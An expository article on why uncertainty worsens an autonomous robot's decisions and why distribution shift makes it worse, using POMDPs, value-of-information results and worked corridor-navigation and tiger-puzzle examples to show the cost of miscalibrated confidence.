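# Why uncertainty about the environment degrades an autonomous agent's decisions, and why distribution shift makes it worse

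## What does a robot have to know to decide well, and what is distribution shift?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements toward a goal, with no person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and the wheeled carriers that bring parcels to people's doors. A welding robot mostly does not fit this description, because engineers lay out the factory floor around it so that nothing unexpected happens. A delivery robot has to cope with locked doors, wet floors and people who step backwards without looking, and it must act before it knows everything relevant to its choice. Researchers in robotics, decision theory and machine learning have studied how this missing knowledge worsens a robot's decisions, and why the effect tends to be greater when the robot works somewhere unlike the places where it learned.

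### The decision loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a robot's work as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot turns raw signals from cameras, laser scanners and motors into a description of what is near it. It merges these descriptions over time into an estimate of where it is and what surrounds it, and uses that estimate to choose a course. The motors carry out the course while a controller corrects deviations. The movement changes what the sensors pick up, and the loop repeats. In practice the stages run in parallel at different rates. On a quadrotor drone, object detection may handle about 30 camera frames a second and the planner may produce about ten plans, but the 3D map updates only about twice a second, so the planner often works from a map that is a few tenths of a second old.

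Anything that runs such a loop is called an *agent*. Gammelli and colleagues define the *state* as the smallest set of variables that, together with the coming actions, determines the system's future, regardless of how the system got there. For a car in a city, position, heading and speed may be enough, but a racing car's state also includes variables describing its tyres. An *observation* is what the sensors report, which is usually less than the full state. For example, a satellite receiver may report position but not heading. An *action* is anything the agent can do, from a motor command to a turn at a junction. A *policy* is the rule, now often a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into an action.

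To call one policy better than another, one needs a *cost*, a number that the agent should keep low, such as metres travelled or seconds lost. (Many authors use a *reward* instead, which the agent should keep high.) One also needs a *horizon*, the number of steps over which the costs count. With sₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the action, the standard model is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

where wₜ is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. The measure of a policy π over a horizon of T steps is its expected total cost,

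J(π) = E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ]

with cₜ for the cost at step t and E for the average over everything the disturbances might do. The best policy has the lowest J. Because J is an average, a good decision can still turn out badly: a delivery robot that takes the more promising of two corridors has decided well even on the day it proves the wrong one.

If the policy fully observes the state, the problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A computer can solve small MDPs exactly by working backward. It finds the best last action for every state, then the best action one step earlier given what will follow, and so on to the start.

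In a *partially observable* decision problem, or POMDP, the state evolves as before, but the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. The best it can do is keep a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and choose actions based on that belief. Each new observation shifts probability toward the states that make it likely. If a robot gives even odds to a door ahead being open or shut, and its sensor is right four times in five, one reading of "open" raises its belief that the door is open to 80%. These probabilities help only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. When the robot is 90% confident, for example, it should be right nine times in ten.

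Under partial observation, an agent may act only to gather information about the state, which would be pointless in an MDP, where it already knows the state. Partial observation also makes the problem much harder to solve, because a belief assigns a probability to each possible state, and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, notes that the usual algorithms for MDPs become intractable even for small POMDPs, although approximate solvers have handled problems with millions of states.

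### Where the uncertainty comes from

Real robots nearly always face a POMDP. Their sensors are noisy, and walls and distance hide much of the space they have to cross. Their actions do not always produce the intended movement, other agents move according to their own plans, and the function f that the robot uses to predict all this is only a model. The uncertainty also grows over time, which Paudel describes as uncertainties about the present compounding into the future. A robot that cannot tell where it is to within a metre will be even less sure of where it will be ten moves later.

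These sources of uncertainty differ in what would reduce them. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, such as the jitter in a distance reading, comes from chance in the world or noise in a sensor, and more training data does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a closer look could reduce it. For example, a robot that doesn't know what is behind a closed door can find out by opening it.

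When a robot's action misses, the error may be random or something the robot can learn to predict. If a wheel slips at random on a wet floor, the robot can't predict which turn of the wheel will slip next, however much data it has, but if the left motor always pulls a little, it can measure that bias in a few minutes. Human behaviour also includes both kinds of uncertainty. A pedestrian at the kerb may already have decided whether to cross, and the robot may be able to tell by watching for another second, but some of what people do is unpredictable.

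An imperfect model is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty, and probably the most treacherous one, because the agent uses the faulty model to compute its beliefs. A robot that is unsure which of two doors is open can represent that doubt correctly as a probability. But if the rule that produces the probability is wrong, the number may show no sign of the error.

### How robots learn what to do

For many tasks that involve cameras and clutter, engineers no longer write the policy by hand. One alternative is *imitation learning*, in which an expert, usually a person, demonstrates the task and the robot learns to copy it. The simplest form is *behavior cloning*. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, engineers collect pairs of situations and expert actions, then choose a type of policy, such as a neural network, and a measure of how far the policy's action is from the expert's. Training adjusts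 the policy until that distance is small on average over the recorded pairs. Engineers don't have to specify a cost function because the policy learns from the expert's choices instead.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward. The policy acts, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. This is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous on a real robot, so much of the training happens in simulation, where crashes do no damage.

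The largest current policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA begins as a network trained on images and text from the web, and further training teaches it to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a review of 89 works on VLAs and related models, finds that most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The core of the training data is demonstrations by people who steer the robot remotely, about 10,000 hours of them for the model π0. Developers now add video of people at work, simulated runs and the robot's own attempts, including failures. RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that trains a VLA on its own attempts, demonstrations and expert corrections, roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of the tasks its developers tried.

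Most VLAs for robot arms output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements that the policy predicts at once and the robot carries out before the policy processes a new observation. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 computes 16 actions at a time, which last a little over an eighth of a second at 120 actions a second. Chunks reduce compounding error, the growth of small mistakes as each one leads the agent into less familiar states, but they also make the robot react late to events during a chunk.

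Memory is a bigger gap. Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs use only the current time step. They treat a partially observed problem as if it were fully observed, and keep no explicit belief about what was in view a minute ago. One reason is that long histories take a lot of computation to process. Another is that a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that have nothing to do with why the expert acted. Navigation models more often keep some history, because finding the way depends on where the robot has already been. A policy without memory still has to act on things it cannot see, and for those it has to rely on what was usually true in training.

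### When the world differs from the training data

All these methods assume that the situations a robot meets in use come from the same *distribution* as those in its training, meaning that the same situations are possible and occur with the same frequencies. Training makes the average error small over the training cases, but that average is informative about new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, call the assumption "often unrealistic". It fails as soon as a robot trained in simulation starts work in the real world, because no simulator copies the world exactly. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the *reality gap*.

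*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an agent trained on and those it meets in use. An input or situation unlike those in the training data is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), although Sinha and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of how different it has to be. Their notation makes it possible to separate the kinds of shift. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct output, such as the label "pedestrian" or the right action. The training data consists of pairs of x and y drawn from a joint probability distribution p(x, y). Under distribution shift, the pairs the agent meets in use follow a different joint distribution.

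In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Sinha and colleagues describe a hypothetical delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. A tree is still an obstacle in the dark, but the training data contained hardly any images of trees at night.

In *label shift*, how often each label occurs changes, but the things with that label look the same as before. A pedestrian detector moved to a country with more people on the streets still misses the same share of them as it did at home. But the rule that was best where pedestrians were rare, which was to classify a doubtful shape as a post, is no longer the best one.

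The right answer to the same input can also change, which is called *concept shift*. This can happen when something important changes that the robot does not observe. Suppose nearly all the closed doors in the training building were unlocked, but nearly all those in the new building are locked. A closed door looks the same in both buildings, but the robot should push it in the first and turn around in the second. So in a partially observed world, a shift can greatly affect which action is right without changing the camera images.

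The physics can also change, so that the function f is different and the same command from the same state leads to a new result. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose actuators slowly degrade until its learned model of its own flight becomes dangerously inaccurate. They class this as concept shift, but it deserves separate mention in robotics because it makes the robot mispredict what an action will do even when it perceives its surroundings perfectly.

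Real changes usually fall into more than one category. Nightfall, for example, darkens the images and also empties the pavements. A model can also fail without any shift. It may do badly on a rare input because its finite training set held too few similar examples, even when the training and deployment distributions match exactly. And some shifts do no damage. Sinha and colleagues therefore want roboticists to judge a shift by its effect on the whole robot's performance rather than on the accuracy of one learned component.

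The timing of a shift also affects what the robot has to do. A *static shift* is present from the start of a task, and a *runtime shift* occurs while the robot is acting. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a suite of simulated tests for robot arms, contains 22 static shifts, such as an altered camera view or an unusual starting pose for the arm. Its 20 runtime shifts include objects that move after the arm starts moving and cameras that fail mid-task. Both kinds require skills that carry over to new conditions, but a runtime shift also requires the robot to revise a movement it has already begun.

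A policy's performance under static shifts, which are present from the start of a task, poorly predicts its performance under runtime shifts, which happen during the task. LingBot-VA, one of the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, did better when the receiving object started in a new position than when it moved during the task. But it did much better when the camera changed during the task than when the change was there from the start.

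A robot can also cause a shift by its own behavior, even in a building where nothing has changed. Its inputs depend on what it has just done, unlike those of a program that sorts photographs. The recordings used in behavior cloning show the situations an expert got into, but the robot's own errors take it into others. For instance, an expert driver seldom drifts toward the kerb, so the data contain few examples of how to steer away from it. Gammelli and colleagues treat this as a form of covariate shift and one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies in the real world.

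### The claim under examination

"Any kind of uncertainty impedes the agent's abilities to make better decisions," Paudel writes in a discussion of open problems at the end of his survey. His reason is that whatever a robot infers about an unknown environment may be inaccurate. Distribution shift makes this worse, he argues, because the robot handles its uncertainty with learned methods, and under shift the assumptions in those methods tend not to match the actual environment. The robot's decisions are then likely to be poor or even catastrophic.

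Paudel argues this mainly for navigation and does not measure either effect. Taken literally, "any kind" is too strong, because a delivery robot can decide just as well without knowing the colour of the walls ahead. The part about assumptions is more interesting. In many of the systems Paudel surveyed, the assumptions sat in separate learned parts, such as a pedestrian detector or a collision predictor, which engineers could test one at a time. In a VLA, they are unwritten and spread over billions of parameters.

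## What does uncertainty cost an agent whose model of the world is correct?

A delivery robot in an office building it has never visited must choose between two corridors at each junction, and only one leads toward its destination. The robot drives 10 m if it chooses the right corridor. A wrong choice adds 40 m, because the robot drives to a dead end and back before it takes the other corridor. It can also find out which corridor is right before choosing, by making a 6 m detour to a spot with a view down both.

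A robot that knew the building would pay 10 m per junction. This one has a predictor, a network that picks the more promising corridor from camera images and is right with probability p. Suppose that the robot also knows p, so its confidence is calibrated. That is what a correct model amounts to here. The average costs of its two options are then

entering at once: 10 + 40(1 − p)

looking first: 10 + 6 = 16

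The two are equal when 40(1 − p) = 6, which gives p = 0.85. The robot should look if p is below 0.85 and go straight in if it is above.

| Confidence in the chosen corridor | Enter at once | Look first | Better option | Extra cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 m | 16 m | look | 6 m |
| 70% | 22 m | 16 m | look | 6 m |
| 85% | 16 m | 16 m | either | 6 m |
| 90% | 14 m | 16 m | enter | 4 m |
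| 97% | 11.2 m | 16 m | enter | 1.2 m |
| 100% | 10 m | 16 m | enter | 0 m |

At 90%, the robot goes in without looking and drives 14 m on average. Over 100 junctions, it takes about ten wrong turns and drives 1,400 m, which is still 200 m less than if it looked every time.

The last column shows how much farther the robot travels than the 10 m it would travel if it knew the answer. The difference never exceeds 6 m, because the robot can always find out by travelling an extra 6 m. If it couldn't look, a guess with a 50% chance of being right would add 20 m. The extra distance therefore depends on what the robot can do about its uncertainty, as well as on how unsure it is.

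### Updating a belief

The agent starts with the predictor's p and updates it with each new sensor reading using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the robot initially considers both corridors equally likely to be correct, and its sensor is correct 85% of the time. The first reading favours the left corridor. Multiplying each initial belief by the probability of that reading gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for right, so the belief in left rises from 50% to 85%. The robot is now exactly at the threshold between looking again and entering. If a second reading also favours left, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to 97%. The robot should then enter, with an average travel distance of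 11.2 m. If the second reading favours the other corridor, the belief returns to 50%.

This arithmetic holds only if the two readings' errors are independent. Two camera frames taken through the same glare will probably be wrong together, so the second adds almost no information.

A moving robot must also allow for its own movement. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the paper that brought POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence, give the general rule. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

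b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum spreads the old belief over the places where the action may have taken the robot. The factor in front of the sum gives more weight to places where the observation is likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their example is a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. It moves east and does not see the goal. It is therefore unlikely to have started in the second square, since a move east from there would probably have reached the goal. The agent now assigns a 10% probability to being in the first square and 45% each to the second and fourth. After another move east with no goal in sight, it is 74% sure that it is in the fourth square, even though all the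 squares it has seen look the same.

Kaelbling and colleagues study how sure an agent should be before it acts, using a puzzle with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the indicated door would lose 6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. When the game repeats indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, which corresponds to the 97% belief computed above. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five.

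### The value of information

The tiger puzzle and the corridor both come down to whether a piece of information is worth its price. The *value of information* is the drop in expected cost that an agent gains by learning something before it acts. Let b(s) be the agent's belief in state s, and c(a, s) the cost of action a in that state. The value of learning the state exactly is

V = minₐ Σₛ b(s) c(a, s) − Σₛ b(s) minₐ c(a, s)

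In the first term, the agent picks one action for all the states it considers possible, and in the second, it picks the best action for each state. If the corridor robot is 90% sure, the first term is 14 m and the second is 10 m. Perfect information would save it 4 m on average, which is less than the 6 m it takes to look. If the robot is only 70% sure, the saving rises to 12 m, so looking is worthwhile.

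When a sensor is imperfect, as most are, the second term becomes an average over the possible readings, assuming the agent takes the best action for its updated belief after each one. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of the left corridor and gets a reading from the 85% sensor that adds no distance. If the reading favours the right, Bayes' rule lowers the belief in left to 61%. A robot that can only choose a corridor will still go left, so the reading is worth nothing to it. But if the robot can also look, which adds 6 m, it should enter the left corridor when the reading favours left and look when it favours right. Its average distance then falls from 14 m to 11.9 m. The reading is now worth about 2 m because it can change what the robot does.

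The free reading did not make things worse in either case, and this holds in general. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) lays it out step by step. An agent that makes a free observation before acting can choose a separate action for each possible result, while an agent that decides without it must choose one action for all of them. The first agent could still take that same action after every result, so its expected outcome is at least as good. It is strictly better unless some single action is best after every result.

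Good was answering the philosophical question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who wrote about a photographer deciding whether to travel for pictures that need fine weather.

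Good's theorem compares some information with none. An engineer choosing between two sensors needs to compare two sources of information, and Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) addresses this problem. It calls one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent using the first can match any expected losses it could achieve with the second. There are infinitely many decision problems, but this definition is equivalent to a much simpler condition, *garbling*, which means that one can produce the second source's readings by adding noise to the first's without knowing the true state. A blurred photograph is a garbling of the sharp one, so no agent that uses its information well can do better with the blurred one.

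Blackwell proved the equivalence for two possible states in 1951 and left the general case open. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a more general treatment that no longer required a finite number of possible readings. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order is only partial, so some pairs of sensors cannot be ranked. For example, a camera that detects wet floors and a microphone that detects people around a corner are each better for some decisions.

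### When uncertainty is harmless, and when information is harmful

Paudel claimed that any kind of uncertainty impedes an agent's decisions. Good's theorem supports part of this: a single agent with a correct model can't expect to do better by ignoring free information. But uncertainty does no harm if one action is best in every state the agent considers possible. If both corridors joined up again after 10 m, the robot would lose nothing even if it were completely unsure which was which. At the next junction it could be 90% sure and still lose 4 m, so the amount of uncertainty is a poor guide to how much it harms a decision. In practice, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a robot in an office building can sometimes ignore its uncertainty and act as if it were in the most likely place.

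In a partially mapped building, though, many unknowns do affect which way to go, and for those Paudel's claim is about right.

*The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, sets out the conditions for the theorem about free information. One condition is that making the observation must not change the situation. Skyrms's example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. Similarly, a robot that edges into a doorway to find out whether a person will give way may cause the person to stop. The theorem is about a single agent because other agents can react to its observations.

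Another condition is that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the best action. Suppose the robot that is 90% sure of the left corridor is programmed to follow its latest reading whenever it has one. With no reading, it goes left and travels 14 m on average. With a free reading from the 85% sensor, it chooses the wrong corridor 15% of the time and travels 16 m on average. The reading adds 2 m because the rule gives it too much weight.

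Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) showed exactly when this can happen in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, which studies experiments whose data someone else will act on, such as a drug trial that a regulator will judge by a fixed test. They proved that more information never raises the expected loss of a fixed rule that acts on a belief if and only if that loss is a *concave* function of the belief. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. A reading can lead to any of several new beliefs, whose average, weighted by probability, is the original belief. If the loss is concave, its average over the new beliefs is therefore no higher than the loss at the original belief.

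For a robot that chooses well at the junction, the curve is concave. As its belief in the left corridor increases from 0% to 100%, the expected cost rises from 10 m to 16 m, stays flat between 15% and 85%, and falls back to 10 m. Under the bad rule, the curve jumps. With a belief of 61% in the left corridor, the robot goes right at an expected cost of 34.5 m, when even going left would reduce the expected cost to 25.5 m.

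Iqbal and Rainforth's fixed rules include trained prediction models that no longer change. A robot's learned policy is often a rule of this kind, so adding a camera or a better map is not guaranteed to improve its decisions. Similarly, Aladum and Ahmed (2026) found in *MAPLE* that when robots predicted the unseen part of a floor plan as they explored, more accurate predictions did not necessarily lead to better exploration, because how the robot used the predictions also mattered. Aladum and Ahmed's method generates several plausible maps and works out what the robot would see in each, which preserves the differences between the maps.

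### Why exact planning is out of reach

A robot with a correct model can calculate the best choice at one junction in a single line, but planning a whole trip is much harder because the plan must specify what to do after every possible sequence of readings. With three actions and two possible readings per step, there are 27 different plans for two steps and over 14 million for four. A ten-step plan contains 1,023 decisions, so there are roughly 10⁴⁸⁸ possible plans. Good algorithms discard most of them without examining each one, but nobody has found a method that stays fast as problems grow.

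There are strong reasons to think that no such method exists. The fully observed problem has long been solvable in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that with partial observation and a fixed number of steps, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially long. They also found that even after unlimited computation in advance, a robot most likely could not carry out the best policy efficiently while it was moving.

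Finding a nearly optimal plan can also be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several kinds of POMDP, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to guarantee a policy within any constant factor of the best one. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out that if the task has no fixed end, computing the exact best value is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP, however long it runs.

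These results all concern the worst case. Particular POMDPs can still be easy, as the corridor is, and approximate solvers have handled problems with millions of states. But a robot in an unknown building first needs a POMDP to solve, and to plan exactly it would need a probability for every building it might be in. *Learning Augmented, Multi-Robot Long-Horizon Navigation in Partially Mapped Environments* (2023) calls such a distribution "difficult to obtain in general". *Follow the Signs* (2026), which uses door numbers and signs to guide a robot, describes a state space with no upper limit, because any square of the floor plan could contain any text. Classical solvers require an explicit model of the states and observations, which nobody can write down in this case.

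So a navigating robot rarely has the correct model that the theorems assume. It can instead work with a simplified decision problem, using learned estimates for the quantities it can't compute.

### Learning over Subgoals

*Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments* (Stein, Bradley and Roy, 2018) introduces one such simplification for robots that must reach a distant point in a partly mapped building. The planner places a *subgoal* wherever mapped free space borders unseen space. A single action then covers the whole drive to one of these borders and the exploration beyond it, until the robot either reaches the goal or finds no way through.

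This leaves the robot with a handful of choices at a time, instead of every possible floor plan. Paudel and Stein (2023), in *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction*, whose main subject is choosing among learned navigation policies, write the expected cost of subgoal a under belief b as

Q(b, a) = D(b, a) + P_S(a) R_S(a) + (1 − P_S(a)) [ R_E(a) + min Q(b, a′) ]

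where the minimum is over the remaining subgoals a′. The terms have the following meanings:

- D is the distance to the subgoal through space the robot has already mapped, so the robot can compute it directly.
- P_S is the probability that the goal can be reached by way of this subgoal.
- R_S is the expected distance from the subgoal to the goal if the way is open.
- R_E is the expected cost of exploring beyond the subgoal if it leads nowhere.
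- The minimum is the cost of the next-best subgoal, which the robot must try after a failure.

The robot computes Q for each subgoal and heads for the one with the lowest value.

The corridor junction is a small case of this equation. The robot is already at the junction, so D is zero. P_S is the predictor's p, a success costs R_S = 10 m, and a failed exploration costs R_E = 40 m, including the way back. After a failure only the other corridor remains. It must be the right one, so it costs another 10 m. Putting these in gives

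Q = 10p + (1 − p)(40 + 10) = 10 + 40(1 − p)

which is the cost of entering at once. If the left corridor has a 70% chance of being right, trying it first costs 22 m on average, and trying the other one first costs 38 m.

The equation leaves out the 6 m look because its only actions are exploring subgoals. A robot that followed it strictly would enter the left corridor at 70% and travel 22 m, although looking first would reduce that to 16 m. The planner updates the map and recomputes its choice after every short movement, so it does use what it happens to see on the way, but it doesn't plan a detour just to see more. This is one drawback of making the problem small enough to solve.

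A neural network estimates P_S, R_S and R_E. In Paudel and Stein's version, it receives a panoramic image centred on the subgoal, along with the relative positions of the subgoal and the goal. They produce the training data by sending a robot through hundreds of maps with a simple hand-written planner. Because they have the complete map of each training environment, they can label every image with whether a path to the goal existed beyond that subgoal and how long it was. If no path existed, the label is an approximate distance to the dead end.

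In simulated trips through real floor plans, Stein and colleagues found that the learned planner reduced the expected travel distance by 21% compared with an optimistic planner, which treats unseen space as open until it finds a wall and so drives into many dead ends. When the network's estimates are bad, the learned planner travels farther, but it still reaches the goal if a path exists because it keeps trying unexplored space.

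More recent work keeps the structure of the equation but changes where the probabilities come from. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments* (Paudel, Khanal and colleagues, 2026), a robot looks for household objects in a home where it knows the rooms and furniture but not what is in the cupboards. A large language model estimates P_S, the probability that the object is in a given place, the map provides the travel distances, and the planner then works out the order of search. In 150 simulated homes, this method outperformed an optimistic search by up to 39.2% and asking the language model directly where to look next by up to 11.8%. Tests with a real robot in an apartment showed similar improvements.

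The comparison with asking the language model directly is more informative because both methods use the model's knowledge of where people keep things. The gain comes from letting a planner make the choice by weighing the probabilities against distances and later steps. Engineers can also inspect the probabilities separately from the decision rule.

The equation contains no check on whether those probabilities are right. In Learning over Subgoals, the network learns P_S from the training buildings, where perhaps nine in ten corridors that looked a certain way led to the goal. The robot's estimate of 14 m for such a corridor is correct in a new building only if about nine in ten similar-looking corridors lead to the goal there too.

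## Why does distribution shift make that cost larger?

Suppose the delivery robot's predictor picks the right corridor 95% of the time at junctions with ordinary walls, but only 45% of the time at junctions with glass walls, where reflections can make a dead end look open. In the buildings where the robot trained, 10% of the junctions had glass walls, so the predictor's overall accuracy was 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. The predictor doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of junction, so the robot is 90% confident at all of them, and its confidence is calibrated in those buildings.

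The robot then starts work in a newer office block, where 70% of the junctions have glass walls. The network is unchanged, and its accuracy is still 45% at junctions with glass walls and 95% at the others. Its overall accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 60% because the mix of junctions is different. This kind of change is called a covariate shift.

The robot still estimates that it is right 90% of the time, but its accuracy is now 60%. It looks first only when its estimate is below 85%, so it goes straight in. It expects to drive 14 m per junction but drives an average of 10 + 40 × 0.4 = 26 m. With the correct estimate, it would look first and drive 16 m.

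### Knowing less, and not knowing it

Of the 12 m increase, 2 m comes from the predictor becoming less informative, since even a robot with correct beliefs about its accuracy would now drive 16 m instead of 14 m. The other 10 m comes from the robot not knowing that the predictor has become worse. The table shows how this second part changes with the predictor's actual accuracy.

| Actual accuracy | Robot that still believes 90% | Robot that knows its accuracy | Price of the wrong belief |
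|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 m | 14 m | 0 m |
| 86% | 15.6 m | 15.6 m | 0 m |
| 75% | 20 m | 16 m | 4 m |
| 60% | 26 m | 16 m | 10 m |
| 50% | 30 m | 16 m | 14 m |

A robot that knows its accuracy never travels more than 16 m extra, however bad the predictor gets, because it can always look. A robot with an outdated belief about its accuracy doesn't look, and travels another 4 m for every ten points of accuracy it loses. This supports Paudel's claim that shift makes uncertainty more harmful, at least for a robot that cannot tell that its accuracy has fallen.

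Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive a general formula for the price of a wrong belief when an agent chooses between two actions and the outcome is one of two possibilities. If the wrong confidence changes the agent's choice, the price is

K × |c − t|

and if it doesn't change the choice, the price is zero. Here c is the actual success rate among cases with that stated confidence, and t is the confidence at which the two actions are equally good. K is the sum of the penalties for the two possible mistakes. Entering a wrong corridor costs 34 m more than looking would have, and looking when the corridor was right costs 6 m more than entering, so K is 40 m. The price is then 40 × |0.60 − 0.85| = 10 m, as before.

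Correcting the confidence from 90% to 60% would save those 10 m, but a robot that could also recognise glass would do better. It would enter between ordinary walls, at an average cost of 12 m, and look between glass ones, at 16 m. That averages 14.8 m in the new building, 1.2 m less than correcting the confidence alone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this difference the *grouping* regret, because it comes from giving one confidence to cases with different odds. The robot had a grouping regret of 1.6 m even in the training buildings, where its confidence was calibrated. Calibration is an average over the mix of cases the engineers tested, so a change in the mix can destroy it.

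Overconfidence can waste more of this robot's travel than underconfidence. A robot whose predictor is always right but underconfident wastes at most 6 m per junction on looking. An overconfident robot wastes 14 m per junction if its predictor is no better than a coin toss, and more if the predictor is systematically wrong.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), a paper about planners that value information for its own sake, reports a similar asymmetry in the tiger puzzle. Listening was right 85% of the time, and an ordinary reward-maximising planner that used this figure opened the right door in 99.6% of 2,500 games. When it assumed 95%, it listened too little and its success rate fell to 97.0%, which is more than seven times as many failures. When it assumed 70%, it still succeeded 99.4% of the time. The asymmetry did not hold for the information-seeking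 planner in a diagnosis puzzle where the agent also chose which test to run. Its success rate fell from 97% to 89% both when it overestimated the tests' accuracy by 10 points and when it underestimated it by 15.

### How longer trips become failed trips

A robot usually has a limit beyond which a delay becomes a failure, though a longer drive within that limit is not the catastrophe that Paudel warns of. On a delivery through ten junctions, a robot that makes k wrong turns drives 100 + 40k metres. If its battery lasts 220 metres, three wrong turns use it up exactly, and a fourth leaves the robot stranded.

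If the errors at different junctions are independent, the number of wrong turns follows a binomial distribution. The chance of four or more wrong turns is about 1.3% at 90% accuracy and about 62% at 60% accuracy. The average trip less than doubles, from 140 m to 260 m, but the robot runs out of power nearly fifty times as often. Looking at every junction would take 160 m and never fail.

Errors often share a cause, so they are not independent. Suppose each building has either glass walls throughout or none, and 10% of the buildings the robot trained in were glass. Its average distance in training is still 14 m per junction, but its chance of running out on a training trip rises from 1.3% to about 9%, because it fails on 90% of trips in glass buildings and almost never in ordinary ones. If 70% of the buildings it later works in are glass, it runs out on about 63% of trips. That is almost the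 same as with independent errors, but the failures are concentrated in the glass buildings.

If one cause made all ten choices right or all ten wrong, the chance of failure would be 10% in training and 40% after the shift. A shared cause therefore makes failure more likely when the average trip is well within the battery's range, and can make it less likely when the average trip is already too long. So average accuracy alone doesn't determine how often a robot fails.

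Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem for a driverless car. Engineers train its vision model on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but on any one trip the car will probably meet only one kind. If the model is bad in fog, it will make one error after another on a foggy day. A robot may survive an occasional missed detection. Sinha and colleagues ask how many in a row would cause a failure and how the robot could anticipate this in time.

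### Bayes' rule passes the fault on

To use a sensor reading, the robot needs to know how reliable the sensor is. A shift can make its estimate of that reliability wrong too, so collecting more evidence may not protect the robot from a bad predictor.

Take the sensor that was right 85% of the time, and suppose that between glass walls it is right only 60% of the time. The robot starts with even odds and gets two independent readings that favour the left corridor. It still uses 85% in Bayes' rule, so its belief in left rises to

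0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 97%

The correct calculation would be

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69%

With a belief of 97%, the robot goes in and expects to drive 11.2 m. On average it will drive 22.3 m, whereas it would have driven 16 m if it had looked. The rule works correctly in both calculations. To justify a belief of 97%, the robot would need a lead of nine readings for one side over the other from a 60% sensor, instead of two.

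The same mistake does more harm in the tiger puzzle of Kaelbling and colleagues. Suppose that the accuracy of listening drops from 85% to 65%. The agent should now wait for a lead of five before opening a door, but it still opens one at a lead of two. It then chooses the right door only 78% of the time, and loses about 15 points per door on average instead of gaining almost 7.

Robots increasingly combine a learned vision model with this kind of belief update. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale et al., 2026) describes a planner in which an image classifier gives a probability for each state, and the belief update multiplies those probabilities by the planner's prior probabilities. In one simulated task, a car has to cross a junction when the light is green and no ambulance is coming. It reads the light from camera images and listens for the ambulance.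 With clean images, the planner scored −3.57, close to the −3.32 of a planner that was always given the true colour of the light. A planner that ignored the camera scored −15.4.

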